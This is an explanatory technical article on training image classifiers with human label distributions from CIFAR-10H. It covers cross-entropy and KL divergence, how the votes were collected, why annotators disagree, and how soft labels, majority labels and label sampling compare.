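# Training image classifiers on human label distributions such as CIFAR-10H

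## One correct label or many human answers

Image classifiers are programs that learn from examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, such as dog, ship or truck. In most datasets, each example is a picture with one category attached, which training treats as the correct answer. Some researchers instead ask many people to label the same picture and train the classifier to reproduce the full distribution of their answers. A much-used dataset for this is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains about 50 human judgments on each of 10,000 small photographs.

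The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10H covers the test images.

One of those test images is labeled deer, but of the 50 people who judged it, 33 chose dog, 13 chose deer and 4 chose horse. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the opening example of disagreement. It is a good example because it is far from obvious what a classifier should learn from it. The classifier could learn the dataset's label, deer, the most common human answer, dog, or the full distribution of answers.

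### From pixels to probabilities

The picture enters the classifier as 3,072 numbers: 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a great many adjustable weights, turns these into ten scores, one per class. The scores are the *logits*. They can be any real numbers, including negative ones, so they are not yet probabilities. The *softmax* function makes them so by exponentiating each logit $o_j$ and dividing by the sum:

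$$q_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_k \exp(o_k)}$$

Suppose a network given the deer picture outputs logits of 1 for dog, 2.5 for deer and 0 for horse, and very low logits for the other seven classes. These logits are invented for illustration, but the votes are real. The three exponentials are 2.72, 12.18 and 1, which sum to 15.90, so the probabilities are 0.17 for dog, 0.77 for deer and 0.06 for horse. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

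To improve the weights, training needs a target to compare this output with. A *hard label*, or one-hot label, is a target that puts all probability on one class. In the order dog, deer, horse, the hard label for deer is (0, 1, 0). The usual measure of the mismatch is *cross-entropy*, a loss that penalises the model for giving low probability to classes on which the target puts weight. For a target $p$ and a prediction $q$ it is

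$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

With a hard label, every term but one is zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Here that is −log 0.77, or about 0.27. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that a training step reduces this loss by raising the logit of the labelled class and lowering each other logit in proportion to the probability the model gave that class. In this example, the logit for deer rises, the logit for dog falls, and the logit for horse falls a little.

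Training continues to raise the probability of deer even after deer is the top prediction, because the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1 and reaches zero only in the limit. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the logits reduces the loss further without changing any predictions. Hard labels therefore train the model to be as certain about ambiguous images as about clear ones.

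### What fifty votes contain

Two different hard labels are on offer for this picture. The *original label* is the single label that came with the dataset, here deer. The *majority label* is the class that most annotators of the image chose, here dog. (Papers in this field often write "gold" for the first and "silver" for a label that aggregates a crowd's votes.)

A *soft label* is a target that spreads probability over several classes. It can come from another network, or from a formula that moves a little probability from the labelled class to the others. A *human label distribution* is a soft label made from the share of annotators who chose each class for an image. For the deer picture, the shares are 33/50, 13/50 and 4/50, or (0.66, 0.26, 0.08).

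*Entropy* condenses how spread out such a distribution is into one number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The dog, deer and horse terms are 0.27, 0.35 and 0.20, which add up to an entropy of about 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). That is a lot of disagreement for votes that fell on only three classes, since a unanimous vote would have an entropy of 0 and an even split among three classes would have 1.10. An even split among all ten classes would have 2.30.

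When the target is the human label distribution, its entropy is also the lowest cross-entropy a prediction can reach. For this picture that minimum is 0.83, and only a prediction that matches the votes exactly reaches it. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, so it is zero when the prediction and target are the same. The invented prediction of (0.17, 0.77, 0.06) scores very differently against the three possible targets.

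| Target | Dog | Deer | Horse | Entropy of target | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Human label distribution | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 0.63 |

The choice of target therefore affects which class training makes more probable, as well as how confident the model ends up. Training on the original label raises the predicted probability of deer further, while training on either of the other two targets lowers it and raises that of dog.

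Collapsing votes to one class loses information because many different votes give the same label. Fifty votes to nil for dog, the 33–13–4 of this picture and a bare 26–24 all become (1, 0, 0). The label doesn't show how contested the picture was or which classes were in contention. Peterson and colleagues care most about which classes were in contention. They suggest that a network that confuses a dog with a cat may generalise better than one that confuses it with a truck, although an accuracy score counts both simply as errors. One label per picture loses nothing when every other class has probability zero. They point out that only then is the consensus label the best estimate of $p(y|x)$, the probability of each class $y$ given an image $x$.

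Majority voting discards the information about how people disagree, while the one-hot format by itself does little harm. If one randomly chosen person labelled each of a thousand pictures as doubtful as this one, about 660 labels would be dog, 260 deer and 80 horse. A network that could not tell the pictures apart would get its lowest average loss by predicting those same proportions. Dive into Deep Learning makes this point with an unclear picture of a garment that has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt, for which the prediction (0.6, 0.4) has the lowest expected cross-entropy. If the thousand pictures were instead labelled by majority vote, every label would be dog and the proportions would be lost.

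This matters for fewer CIFAR-10 images than the deer example suggests. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), reports that the majority label in CIFAR-10H matches the original label for 99.21% of images. The two differ on about 80 of the 10,000 images, including the deer picture. Nearly everyone agrees on a great many of the others, so the human label distribution is already close to a hard label, and any benefit from soft labels has to come mainly from the contested minority.

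### Why people disagree

The three numbers (0.66, 0.26, 0.08) carry no record of how they arose. At least four quite different situations could produce them.

The image may not contain enough evidence. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a study of pedestrian labels in street scenes, lists the usual causes as blur, distance, poor light, and objects that partly hide one another. It distinguishes label noise, where a correct label is there to be seen and some annotators miss it, from ambiguity, where the true label is "not entirely objectively observable". CIFAR-10 has plenty of ambiguity because its pictures are tiny. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, since people make so few errors on sharp pictures with clearly separate categories that a modest number of votes would reveal little.

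A picture may also show several things. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues examined 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes and one label per image. They found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of the pictures. If a photo contains a terrier and a soccer ball, half the annotators may name one and half the other, and all of them are right. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so a target of 0.5 for each class treats the two labels as alternatives even though both are correct.

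Annotators can also disagree because class definitions overlap. The photo collection LabelMe has the classes "inside city", "tall building" and "street", and one photograph can fit all three. In an example from the survey by Uma and colleagues, the original label is "inside city", but two of three annotators chose "tall building". A sharper image would not settle which label is correct. CIFAR-10 should have little of this problem, since Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes its classes as "completely mutually exclusive", and pickup trucks are excluded from both automobile and truck. Annotators may still disagree if they don't know such rules or lack the expertise to distinguish the classes. ImageNet, for example, has 24 breeds of terrier, which Tsipras and colleagues think non-experts should not be expected to tell apart.

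Finally, people click carelessly. They get bored, or hit the wrong button.

Annotators probably disagreed about the deer picture because it is a small, unclear image of one animal. All 17 people who did not choose dog chose another four-legged mammal, whereas careless clicking would have put some votes on ship, frog or airplane. The classes do not overlap, and a second object is unlikely to explain a three-way split among such similar animals. This explanation is inferred from the vote counts, as no one interviewed the annotators.

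A single person's answers also vary over time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) showed people frames from online videos and asked how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the video showed a given event, such as a wedding. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.673. Five months later, five of the annotators re-rated 60 of their earlier images, and their new ratings correlated with their old ones at only 0.788. Five people is a small sample, and rating confidence is a looser task than picking one of ten labels. But if these correlations are roughly right, much of the apparent disagreement between people would appear even if one person answered twice. Sanders and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in where people look in the image, what background knowledge they have and how they judge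 probabilities, along with some carelessness.

### Noise or signal

Researchers interpret disagreement between annotators in two opposed ways. One is to treat it as noise around a true answer. If the animal in the photo was a deer, anyone who chose another label made a mistake. The survey by Uma and colleagues describes possibly the most widely adopted approach as assuming a single objective truth and aggregating the votes to recover it. The simplest method is majority voting. A more refined one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, also estimates each annotator's error rates. Other researchers discard the contested items.

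This reading is quite plausible for photographs of animals. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, generally argues against assuming a single truth, but grants that the assumption makes sense where people largely agree, and gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example. However, aggregating people's answers does not always settle which label is correct. The majority label for the deer picture contradicts the original label, so someone who believes in one correct answer still has to decide which to trust.

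The other reading is that the disagreement is part of what a model should learn. The survey quotes Aroyo and Welty's (2015) slogan for this view, "disagreement is signal, not noise". Plank prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid, and she reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. Applying this argument requires separating legitimate disagreement from error, which Plank lists among the field's unsolved problems.

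Peterson and colleagues make the more modest claim that human votes are a better *estimate* of $p(y|x)$. One can accept that and still believe that the animal belonged to exactly one species, because the image's 3,072 pixel values may not be enough to determine which. The votes are then useful to the extent that they match the real odds, so among many pictures that draw 66% of votes for dog, about two thirds should be dogs. If they are, a picture like this one, where most of the votes went to what the dataset considers the wrong animal, is an expected exception. If people share a bias, such as a habit of calling any small brown quadruped a dog, a model trained on soft labels learns that bias along with people's uncertainty. This problem mostly doesn't arise for Singh and colleagues, because they hold that a legitimately contested picture has no further answer for the votes to be biased against.

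The choice of target therefore changes which predictions count as mistakes. A network that gives deer a probability of nearly 1 scores perfectly against the original label, but its cross-entropy against the human label distribution is enormous. If a network reproduces the human votes exactly, its top prediction is dog, which is an error when accuracy is measured against the original labels.

Some recent work doesn't choose between treating label variation as signal and treating it as noise. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that most studies pick one, and declines to do so in advance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes both in one statistical model, which starts with a single true value for each item, lets each annotator have a personal version of the truth, and separately accounts for how reliably people express what they believe.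 In those terms, some of the 13 people who chose deer may have been sure they saw one and others may have been guessing, but we can't distinguish them using only fifty single answers to one picture.

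## How CIFAR-10H was collected and what it contains

The fifty answers to the deer picture came from an online task that took each worker about 15 minutes. The researchers ran it to learn how people sort natural pictures into categories. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, a psychology paper by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), gives the fullest description of the task.

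### The task

The researchers hired 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker first practised on 60 pictures from CIFAR-10's training set, in three blocks of 20, and had to repeat any block in which they scored below 75%. They then saw 200 test images, 20 from each class, one at a time. The ten class names appeared in a ring around each picture, and the worker had to click one "as quickly and accurately as possible", with no time limit. The order of the names varied between workers so that a habit of clicking near the top of the ring, for example, would not favour one class.

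Workers saw an attention check after every 20 pictures, using a picture chosen to be unmistakable. The researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. That leaves 2,557 people with 200 pictures each, or 511,400 judgments, the total that Peterson and colleagues report. (The 2020 paper gives 2,570 workers, which doesn't match that total.) Each picture received between 47 and 63 judgments, 51 on average. Workers earned $1.50, or about $6 an hour.

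The workers saw larger pictures than a network does. A 32×32 picture is tiny on a modern screen, so the researchers enlarged each one to 160×160 pixels by interpolation, which computes the new pixels from the old ones. Interpolation adds no information, but it helps people see the pictures. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) note in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that it makes the pictures less ambiguous, and Battleday and colleagues say that most of them are identifiable once enlarged. The votes therefore probably understate how unsure people would be about the original thumbnails.

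The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because they wanted some disagreement, but they enlarged the pictures so that most would remain recognisable. The dataset also contains more borderline cases than datasets whose makers selected a good example of the category each time, and its test set is small enough for people to label in full. Low resolution also affects why workers are unsure. Battleday and colleagues liken it to removing information from the picture, whereas older laboratory experiments made categories hard to tell apart by using very similar stimuli. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H would presumably vanish if the workers could see the original photographs.

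### How much people disagree

On average, the workers chose the original label 95% of the time. This rate ranged from 71% to 100% across workers and from 0% to 100% across pictures, so at least one picture got no votes for its original label.

The other 5% comes to about 25,600 votes, or 2.6 per picture. If those votes were spread at random, only about 7% of pictures would be unanimous (0.95^51). The real share is about five times as large. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, count 3,565 unanimous pictures, or 35.7%, and Battleday and colleagues put the figure at around 34%. Disagreement is therefore concentrated, and Peterson and colleagues found most of it in about 30% of the pictures. Battleday and colleagues sorted the pictures into three bands of entropy, with about 8,800 in the lowest, 1,000 in the middle and 200 in the highest.

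Singh and Pakrashi also report an average entropy of 0.075, on a scale where 1 is an even split over all ten classes. That is 0.17 nats, the unit used for the deer picture, or about the entropy of a 49-to-2 vote. The deer picture's entropy, 0.83 nats, is almost five times the average.

People most often confuse cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks, and they disagree most about images in the deer and cat classes. When they disagree about an image, their votes usually split between only two classes, though the exact share is unclear. Collins and colleagues state that about 77.2% of CIFAR-10H images "have mass on only two labels", without specifying which images they counted. They can't mean exactly two labels among all 10,000 images, because more than a third have votes for only one. If they mean at most two labels, then about 42% of all images have exactly two and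 23% have three or more. If they counted only the images with some disagreement, then about 50% of all images have exactly two and 15% have three or more. The first reading seems likelier, since Battleday and colleagues say that for most images the votes cluster in one or two categories. On either reading, the three-way split over the deer picture is less typical than a two-way split.

The majority label in CIFAR-10H differs from the original label for only 0.79% of images. A change in an image's top label after people annotate it again is called a *mode shift*. How often this happens depends on the dataset and on how annotators are asked. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) reports mode shifts in about 3% of a sample from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with about six annotators per image. Mode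 shifts matter for experiments because they mean soft labels can also help by correcting wrong labels, though CIFAR-10H has few labels to correct.

### Predicting the votes

Battleday and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to compare two long-debated models of how people represent categories, this time with natural images. In a *prototype* model, the mind stores an average member of the category and compares each new object with it. In an *exemplar* model, the mind stores every member it has seen and adds up the new object's similarity to each one. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly favoured exemplar models, but they used simple artificial stimuli that a few numbers could describe.

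For that they needed to turn each picture into a list of features. They tried five ways of doing this: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, the features of a network trained without labels, and those of two classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with the ordinary hard labels. Both kinds of model then convert similarity into a probability that a person will choose class $i$ for picture $y$:

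$$p(i\,|\,y) = \frac{S(y, C_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j S(y, C_j)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $S(y, C_i)$ is the similarity of the picture to class $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how consistently people pick the most similar class. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, $S = e^{-d}$, so for a prototype model the formula is the softmax again, with $-\gamma d$ as the logit. The distance $d$ is a weighted sum of squared differences between the picture's features and the class average. In the more flexible models, the researchers fitted the weights to the human votes and left the networks unchanged.

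The choice of features mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Models built on the two classifiers' features predicted the votes well, and those built on the other three did poorly. The best cognitive models with DenseNet features also predicted the votes better than the network's own softmax probabilities did. Nearly all of this advantage came from pictures that people found uncertain, as there was little left to improve on the easy ones. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common choice 3% more often than the network did.

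A classifier trained only on hard labels evidently computes features that can predict much of the human disagreement, even though its output probabilities reproduce that disagreement less well. Reweighting the features closed part of the gap.

The result on prototypes is less secure. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, a 2019 preprint by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, reported in its abstract that prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but the published version says only that they can perform comparably. Battleday and colleagues also caution that training shapes a classifier's features so that simple boundaries can separate the classes, which is when prototype models do well. They reply that prototype models also performed about as well as exemplar models when the features were raw pixels or edges, but no model predicted people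 well from those features.

### What a forced choice measures

Each worker had to choose exactly one class. There was no way to answer "probably an automobile, possibly a truck", or to say that the picture was unrecognisable. The human label distribution is therefore the share of people whose *best guess* was a given class. That can differ from how probable people thought the class was. If worker $m$ gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k^m$ and clicks on $y^m$, the two quantities for $M$ workers are

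$$P_{\text{votes}}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y^m = k] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{beliefs}}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^m$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y^m = k]$ is 1 if the worker clicked on $k$ and 0 otherwise. They coincide when every worker is certain. Collins and colleagues give the extreme case in which they don't: if everyone is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, the vote is unanimous. The vote can even pick the wrong favourite. Suppose 26 workers are 51% sure that they see a dog and 49% sure of a deer, while 25 others are 90% sure of the deer. Dog wins by 26 to 25, although the average belief in deer is 69%. Adding more workers of the same two kinds would not fix this.

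The exact 51% case is unlikely to occur. People's impressions of a picture vary, and when the odds are nearly even, small variations are enough to change some people's choices, so the vote should split. Milder doubt is a bigger problem. If every worker is between 75% and 95% sure of automobile, they all click automobile, and the votes don't record the possibility of a truck. We can't tell from the votes how often this happened among the 3,565 unanimous pictures. Collins and colleagues avoid the problem by asking each annotator for probabilities, and Pavlovic and colleagues by asking "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every class.

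Haste has the opposite effect, creating disagreement about images that may be clear. Collins and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10H workers' response times for the images in their own study, most of which were among the most contested in the dataset, and found a median of about 1.8 seconds. At that pace, some clicks will be mistakes. If only 1% were, about 40% of clear images would get at least one mistaken vote, because each image has about 51 votes. Singh and Pakrashi count 6,435 images on which workers disagree, but a single dissenting vote is enough to include an image, so the count is a poor estimate of how many are ambiguous.

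The same arithmetic limits how much of the disagreement can come from slips. If slips are equally likely on every picture, their rate can't be above about 2%, because otherwise fewer than 35.7% of the pictures would have unanimous votes. Since 5% of votes go against the original label, slips can explain at most two fifths of those. Stray clicks should also be spread across many classes, because the ring was shuffled, but people's second choices mostly go to lookalikes. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the pictures themselves.

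Screening could also distort the votes by removing people who honestly see the images differently. The practice blocks are the main concern because they scored workers against the original labels. But the passing threshold was low enough that a worker who is right 95% of the time would fail a block only about three times in ten thousand. One who is right 80% of the time would pass four blocks in five and could retry after failing. The attention checks used only clear pictures, so failing them suggests inattention rather than genuine disagreement. Collins and colleagues did not exclude anyone for low accuracy alone, and their annotators' first choice matched the original label only about 84% of the time. Because they had deliberately picked ambiguous images, that figure is weak evidence about the effect of screening.

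A better comparison is CIFAR-10N, which has three labels from different people for each CIFAR-10 training image. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that its single annotators were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate. The images differ from those in CIFAR-10H but are of the same kind, so most of the 12-point gap presumably reflects differences in the workers and the task setup. CIFAR-10H is therefore unusually clean. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which proposes a method for combining labels from several annotators, calls its level of agreement "unrealistically high" for a typical dataset with multiple annotators. For a harder test, the researchers started with the 25 least accurate workers and added others in order of increasing accuracy until every image had at least one label, which took 511 people.

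Such reconstructions are possible because the public data include the individual votes. TensorFlow's *cifar10_h* page lists an annotator number, a reaction time and a trial index for each vote, alongside the averaged soft label. Researchers who distrust the fastest votes can drop them and recompute the distributions.

### Votes for the test images only

The most serious limit for training is that the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set still have one label each. Anyone who wants to train on the human votes has at most the 10,000 test images, and fewer after setting some aside for evaluation. Battleday and colleagues chose the test set because they wanted to compare people with networks on images the networks had not learned from. Peterson and colleagues likewise see such datasets mainly as testing environments.

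Researchers get around this in two ways. Some swap the roles of the two sets. Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9,000 of the test images at a time and measured accuracy on the 50,000 training images. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) does much the same with 9,500. Others first train a network on the 50,000 hard labels and then *fine-tune* it, which means continuing to train it on the images with human votes.

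Training from scratch on CIFAR-10H and fine-tuning on it both make the results harder to interpret. A network trained from scratch on 9,000 images is much weaker than one trained on 50,000, and a weak network may benefit more from richer labels. Fine-tuning starts from a strong network that hard labels have already made overconfident, so part of any benefit may come from correcting that overconfidence. Fine-tuning also adds new images, which could help regardless of their labels. A fair comparison therefore needs a control network fine-tuned on the same images with their original hard labels. Once a network has trained on some of the test images, its accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set no longer measures performance on new images.

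## From votes to a training signal

To train on human votes, researchers must convert them into a target that a loss function can compare with the network's output. Most divide each class's vote count by the total number of votes and keep the cross-entropy loss used with hard labels. Peterson and colleagues derive this method from the usual goal of training, a low loss on labels the network has not seen.

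### Cross-entropy against the votes

Training on hard labels minimises $\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x_i, y_i)$, the total loss of a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ over the training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$. What matters in the end is the loss on new images. If a new image could carry any of several labels, the loss to expect on it is an average over those labels, weighted by how probable each one is. For one new image $x$, that average is

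$$\sum_c p(c\,|\,x)\;\mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x, c)$$

When one class has probability 1, the terms for all other classes are zero, so a hard label is enough to compute the sum. Otherwise, computing it also requires the probabilities of the other classes. Nobody knows these, so Peterson and colleagues use the shares of human votes instead. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the network's predicted probability for the label, the sum becomes $-\sum_c p_c \log q_c$, which is the cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ between the human label distribution $p$ and the prediction $q$.

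Averaging ordinary hard-label losses over the votes gives the same cross-entropy. If we make 50 copies of the deer picture and label each with one vote (33 dog, 13 deer, 4 horse), the average loss is $-0.66\log q_{\text{dog}} - 0.26\log q_{\text{deer}} - 0.08\log q_{\text{horse}}$. So dividing the vote counts by their total discards only who cast which vote and how many votes there were.

To prove that the cross-entropy is lowest at $q = p$, subtract the target's entropy and use the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Summing over the classes that received votes,

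$$H(p,q) - H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c} \;\ge\; -\sum_c p_c\left(\frac{q_c}{p_c} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_c q_c \;\ge\; 0$$

The left-hand side, the KL divergence, is zero only when every $q_c$ equals $p_c$, which leaves the floor $H(p)$.

For the deer picture, the lowest possible loss is 0.83 nats. Suppose one network predicts (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for dog, deer and horse, and another predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Both give dog the highest probability. The first network's loss is about 1.41 nats, of which 1.02 come from assigning only 2% to deer. The second network's loss is about 0.83, less than 0.01 above the minimum. If the target were the majority label instead, the first network would have the lower loss, 0.03 compared with 0.51.

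The KL divergence is not symmetric, and Singh and colleagues argue that only this direction suits human votes because the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, would drive the prediction onto a single class. In their example, with $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, they mistakenly place the minimum of the reverse divergence at $(1, 0, 0)$, where its value is 0.51. The minimum is zero, at $q = p$. The two directions lead to different predictions only if the network cannot match $p$. A more practical reason to avoid the reverse direction on CIFAR-10H is that it includes the term $q_c \log(q_c/p_c)$, which is infinite for any class without votes because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Seven of the ten classes have no votes for the deer picture.

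### Where the gradient stops

A training step changes the weights according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of them. The logits come first in that calculation. Since $\log q_c = o_c - \log\sum_k \exp(o_k)$ and the target sums to 1, the loss is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c\,o_c + \log\sum_k \exp(o_k)$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $o_j$ is the softmax probability $q_j$, so

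$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial o_j} = q_j - p_j$$

Training lowers a class's logit if the network's probability for that class is higher than its share of the votes, and raises it if the probability is lower. For the invented prediction from earlier, (0.17, 0.77, 0.06), the gradient against the human label distribution is (−0.49, 0.51, −0.02), so a step raises the dog logit, lowers the deer logit by about as much and hardly changes the horse logit.

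The updates stop once $q = p$. For the three classes with votes, this happens at modest differences between logits, with dog 0.93 above deer and 2.11 above horse (the logarithms of 33/13 and 33/4). With a hard label the updates never stop, because $q_j$ never quite reaches 1. Soft labels prevent this only where people disagree. The seven classes without votes still have a target of exactly zero, so training keeps lowering their logits, and on the 3,565 unanimous pictures the human label distribution is a hard label.

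Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, connect this push to the size of network a task needs. They study networks with one hidden layer and two classes, where a margin $\gamma$ measures how well separated the classes are. To get the average classification error below $\epsilon$, their proof for soft labels requires on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ neurons, while the comparable proof for hard labels requires on the order of $1/\gamma^4$, times a logarithmic factor. If $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, that is a million neurons for soft labels and a hundred million for hard labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The intuition is that soft labels let the weights stay close to their random starting values, where the network already has useful features, while hard labels drive them further away.

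In a small experiment, Mandal and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above 4. With four hidden neurons, networks trained on hard labels reached 88.8% accuracy, and those trained on soft labels reached 95.6%. With eight hidden neurons, the accuracies were closer, at 95.8% and 96.6%.

This result is not about human votes. The soft labels in the experiment came from a larger network with 512 hidden neurons, so they also carried information about how a network can solve the task. In the proof, the teacher's probabilities always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, unlike those in a dataset where a third of the targets are unanimous. Both neuron counts are also upper bounds on how many neurons are needed, so a sharper proof for hard labels could narrow the gap.

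### Turning counts into probabilities

Plain division is not the only way to get a distribution from the counts. In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma and colleagues also tried applying the softmax to them. If $d_j$ people chose class $j$, the two versions are

$$p_j = \frac{d_j}{\sum_a d_a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(d_j)}{\sum_a \exp(d_a)}$$

For the deer picture, dividing each count by the total gives 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08, while the softmax gives dog a probability of almost exactly 1. The softmax odds between two classes depend on the difference between their counts, so a lead of 20 votes makes dog $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as deer. With about 50 votes per picture, the softmax amounts to majority voting, and even a 26–24 split becomes 0.88 against 0.12.

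The softmax behaves quite differently when the counts are small. If three people's votes are split (2, 1, 0) over three classes, dividing by the total gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax leaves some probability for the class nobody chose, which is sensible when only three people were asked. How much it leaves depends on the number of classes, since each class without votes adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. With ten classes, the same votes give 0.41 and 0.15 to the two chosen classes, and the other eight share the remaining 0.44.

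| Votes | Division | Softmax of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 13, 4 | 0.66, 0.26, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 26, 24, 0 | 0.52, 0.48, 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 (three classes) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 0 (ten classes) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.41, 0.15, 0.06 for each of the other eight |

Uma and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of target. On CIFAR-10H, division gave 66.6% accuracy and the softmax 65.5%. The softmax was more accurate on the LabelMe photographs, which have about 2.5 votes each (84.9% to 83.5%), and on tagging words in tweets by part of speech, with five votes per word (80.0% to 79.0%). For 11% of the items in those two datasets, nobody had chosen the reference label, so division gives that label zero probability, while the softmax still gives it some. CIFAR-10H has very few such items. The softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10H is close to the 65.7% that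 the same network reached on majority labels, as expected if the softmax merely picks the label with the most votes.

So division is the natural choice with dozens of careful votes per image, and some smoothing helps with a handful of unreliable ones. It is less clear that softmax is the right way to smooth. Statisticians often add a small constant to every count before dividing, which also removes the zeros and has less effect as votes accumulate. Uma and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

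### All the votes or the majority

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) uses a simple statistical model to work out what is lost by majority voting. There are two classes, and $m$ annotators label each item independently. The chance that an annotator answers "yes" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the item's features, and the task is to recover the weights. One can fit a logistic regression either to all the votes, which is the same as fitting it to soft labels, or to each item's majority label.

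When the classifier is trained on all the votes, its weights approach the true ones. Training on majority labels instead gives weights that point in the right direction but are too large, by a factor that grows roughly like $\sqrt{m}$. The classifier then ranks items correctly but is overconfident about all of them, because it has learned how often a *majority* says yes, and adding annotators makes the overconfidence worse. For example, if each annotator has a 66% chance of choosing dog over a single alternative, a majority of 51 annotators chooses it about 99% of the time.

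Training on the individual votes also improves the estimate of the weights' direction, which determines accuracy. The variance of the estimate's error falls in proportion to $1/m$ with all the votes, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the majority vote.

Majority voting is more robust to errors in the model of the annotators. Using all the votes reduces the variance at the faster rate only if the assumed response curve is right and the model accounts for the differences between annotators. Otherwise, additional votes reduce the variance more slowly, and may hardly reduce it at all, while majority voting keeps its $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for cleaning labels when no good model of the annotators is available.

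They recast CIFAR-10H's ten classes as ten yes-or-no questions and fitted such regressions to features from a pretrained network. On the full dataset they saw little difference between the two methods, since most of the images are easy and nearly all the votes on them match the majority label. They then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of the annotators agreed. On these images, using all the votes gave lower classification error, and the advantage appeared as the number of annotators grew.

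*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also favours keeping votes separate, in this case when annotators are few or make many mistakes. This seems to conflict with the theory of Cheng and colleagues, which predicts a wider gap on *less* noisy problems. However, Wei and colleagues treat the votes as imperfect labels, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat the voting probabilities as part of what the classifier should recover.

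### One vote at a time

A network can also learn a distribution from hard labels. *Label sampling* draws one hard label from the human label distribution each time an image comes up in training. The deer picture may count as a dog in one epoch (a full pass through the training images) and as a deer in the next. Peterson and colleagues tried this alongside soft labels because they thought the extra variation might regularise the network, meaning discourage it from memorising its training data.

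In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) add a version called *multipass*, which does not draw labels at random each epoch. It shuffles the list of an image's votes once, then uses one vote per epoch as the label, returning to the start when the list runs out. Over 200 epochs, each of the 50 votes on the deer picture is used exactly four times, so the picture is labelled dog for 132 epochs, deer for 52 and horse for 16. Label sampling would also give 132 dog epochs on average, but a single run would typically differ from that by six or seven. Multipass needs the raw vote counts, not just the probabilities that label sampling uses.

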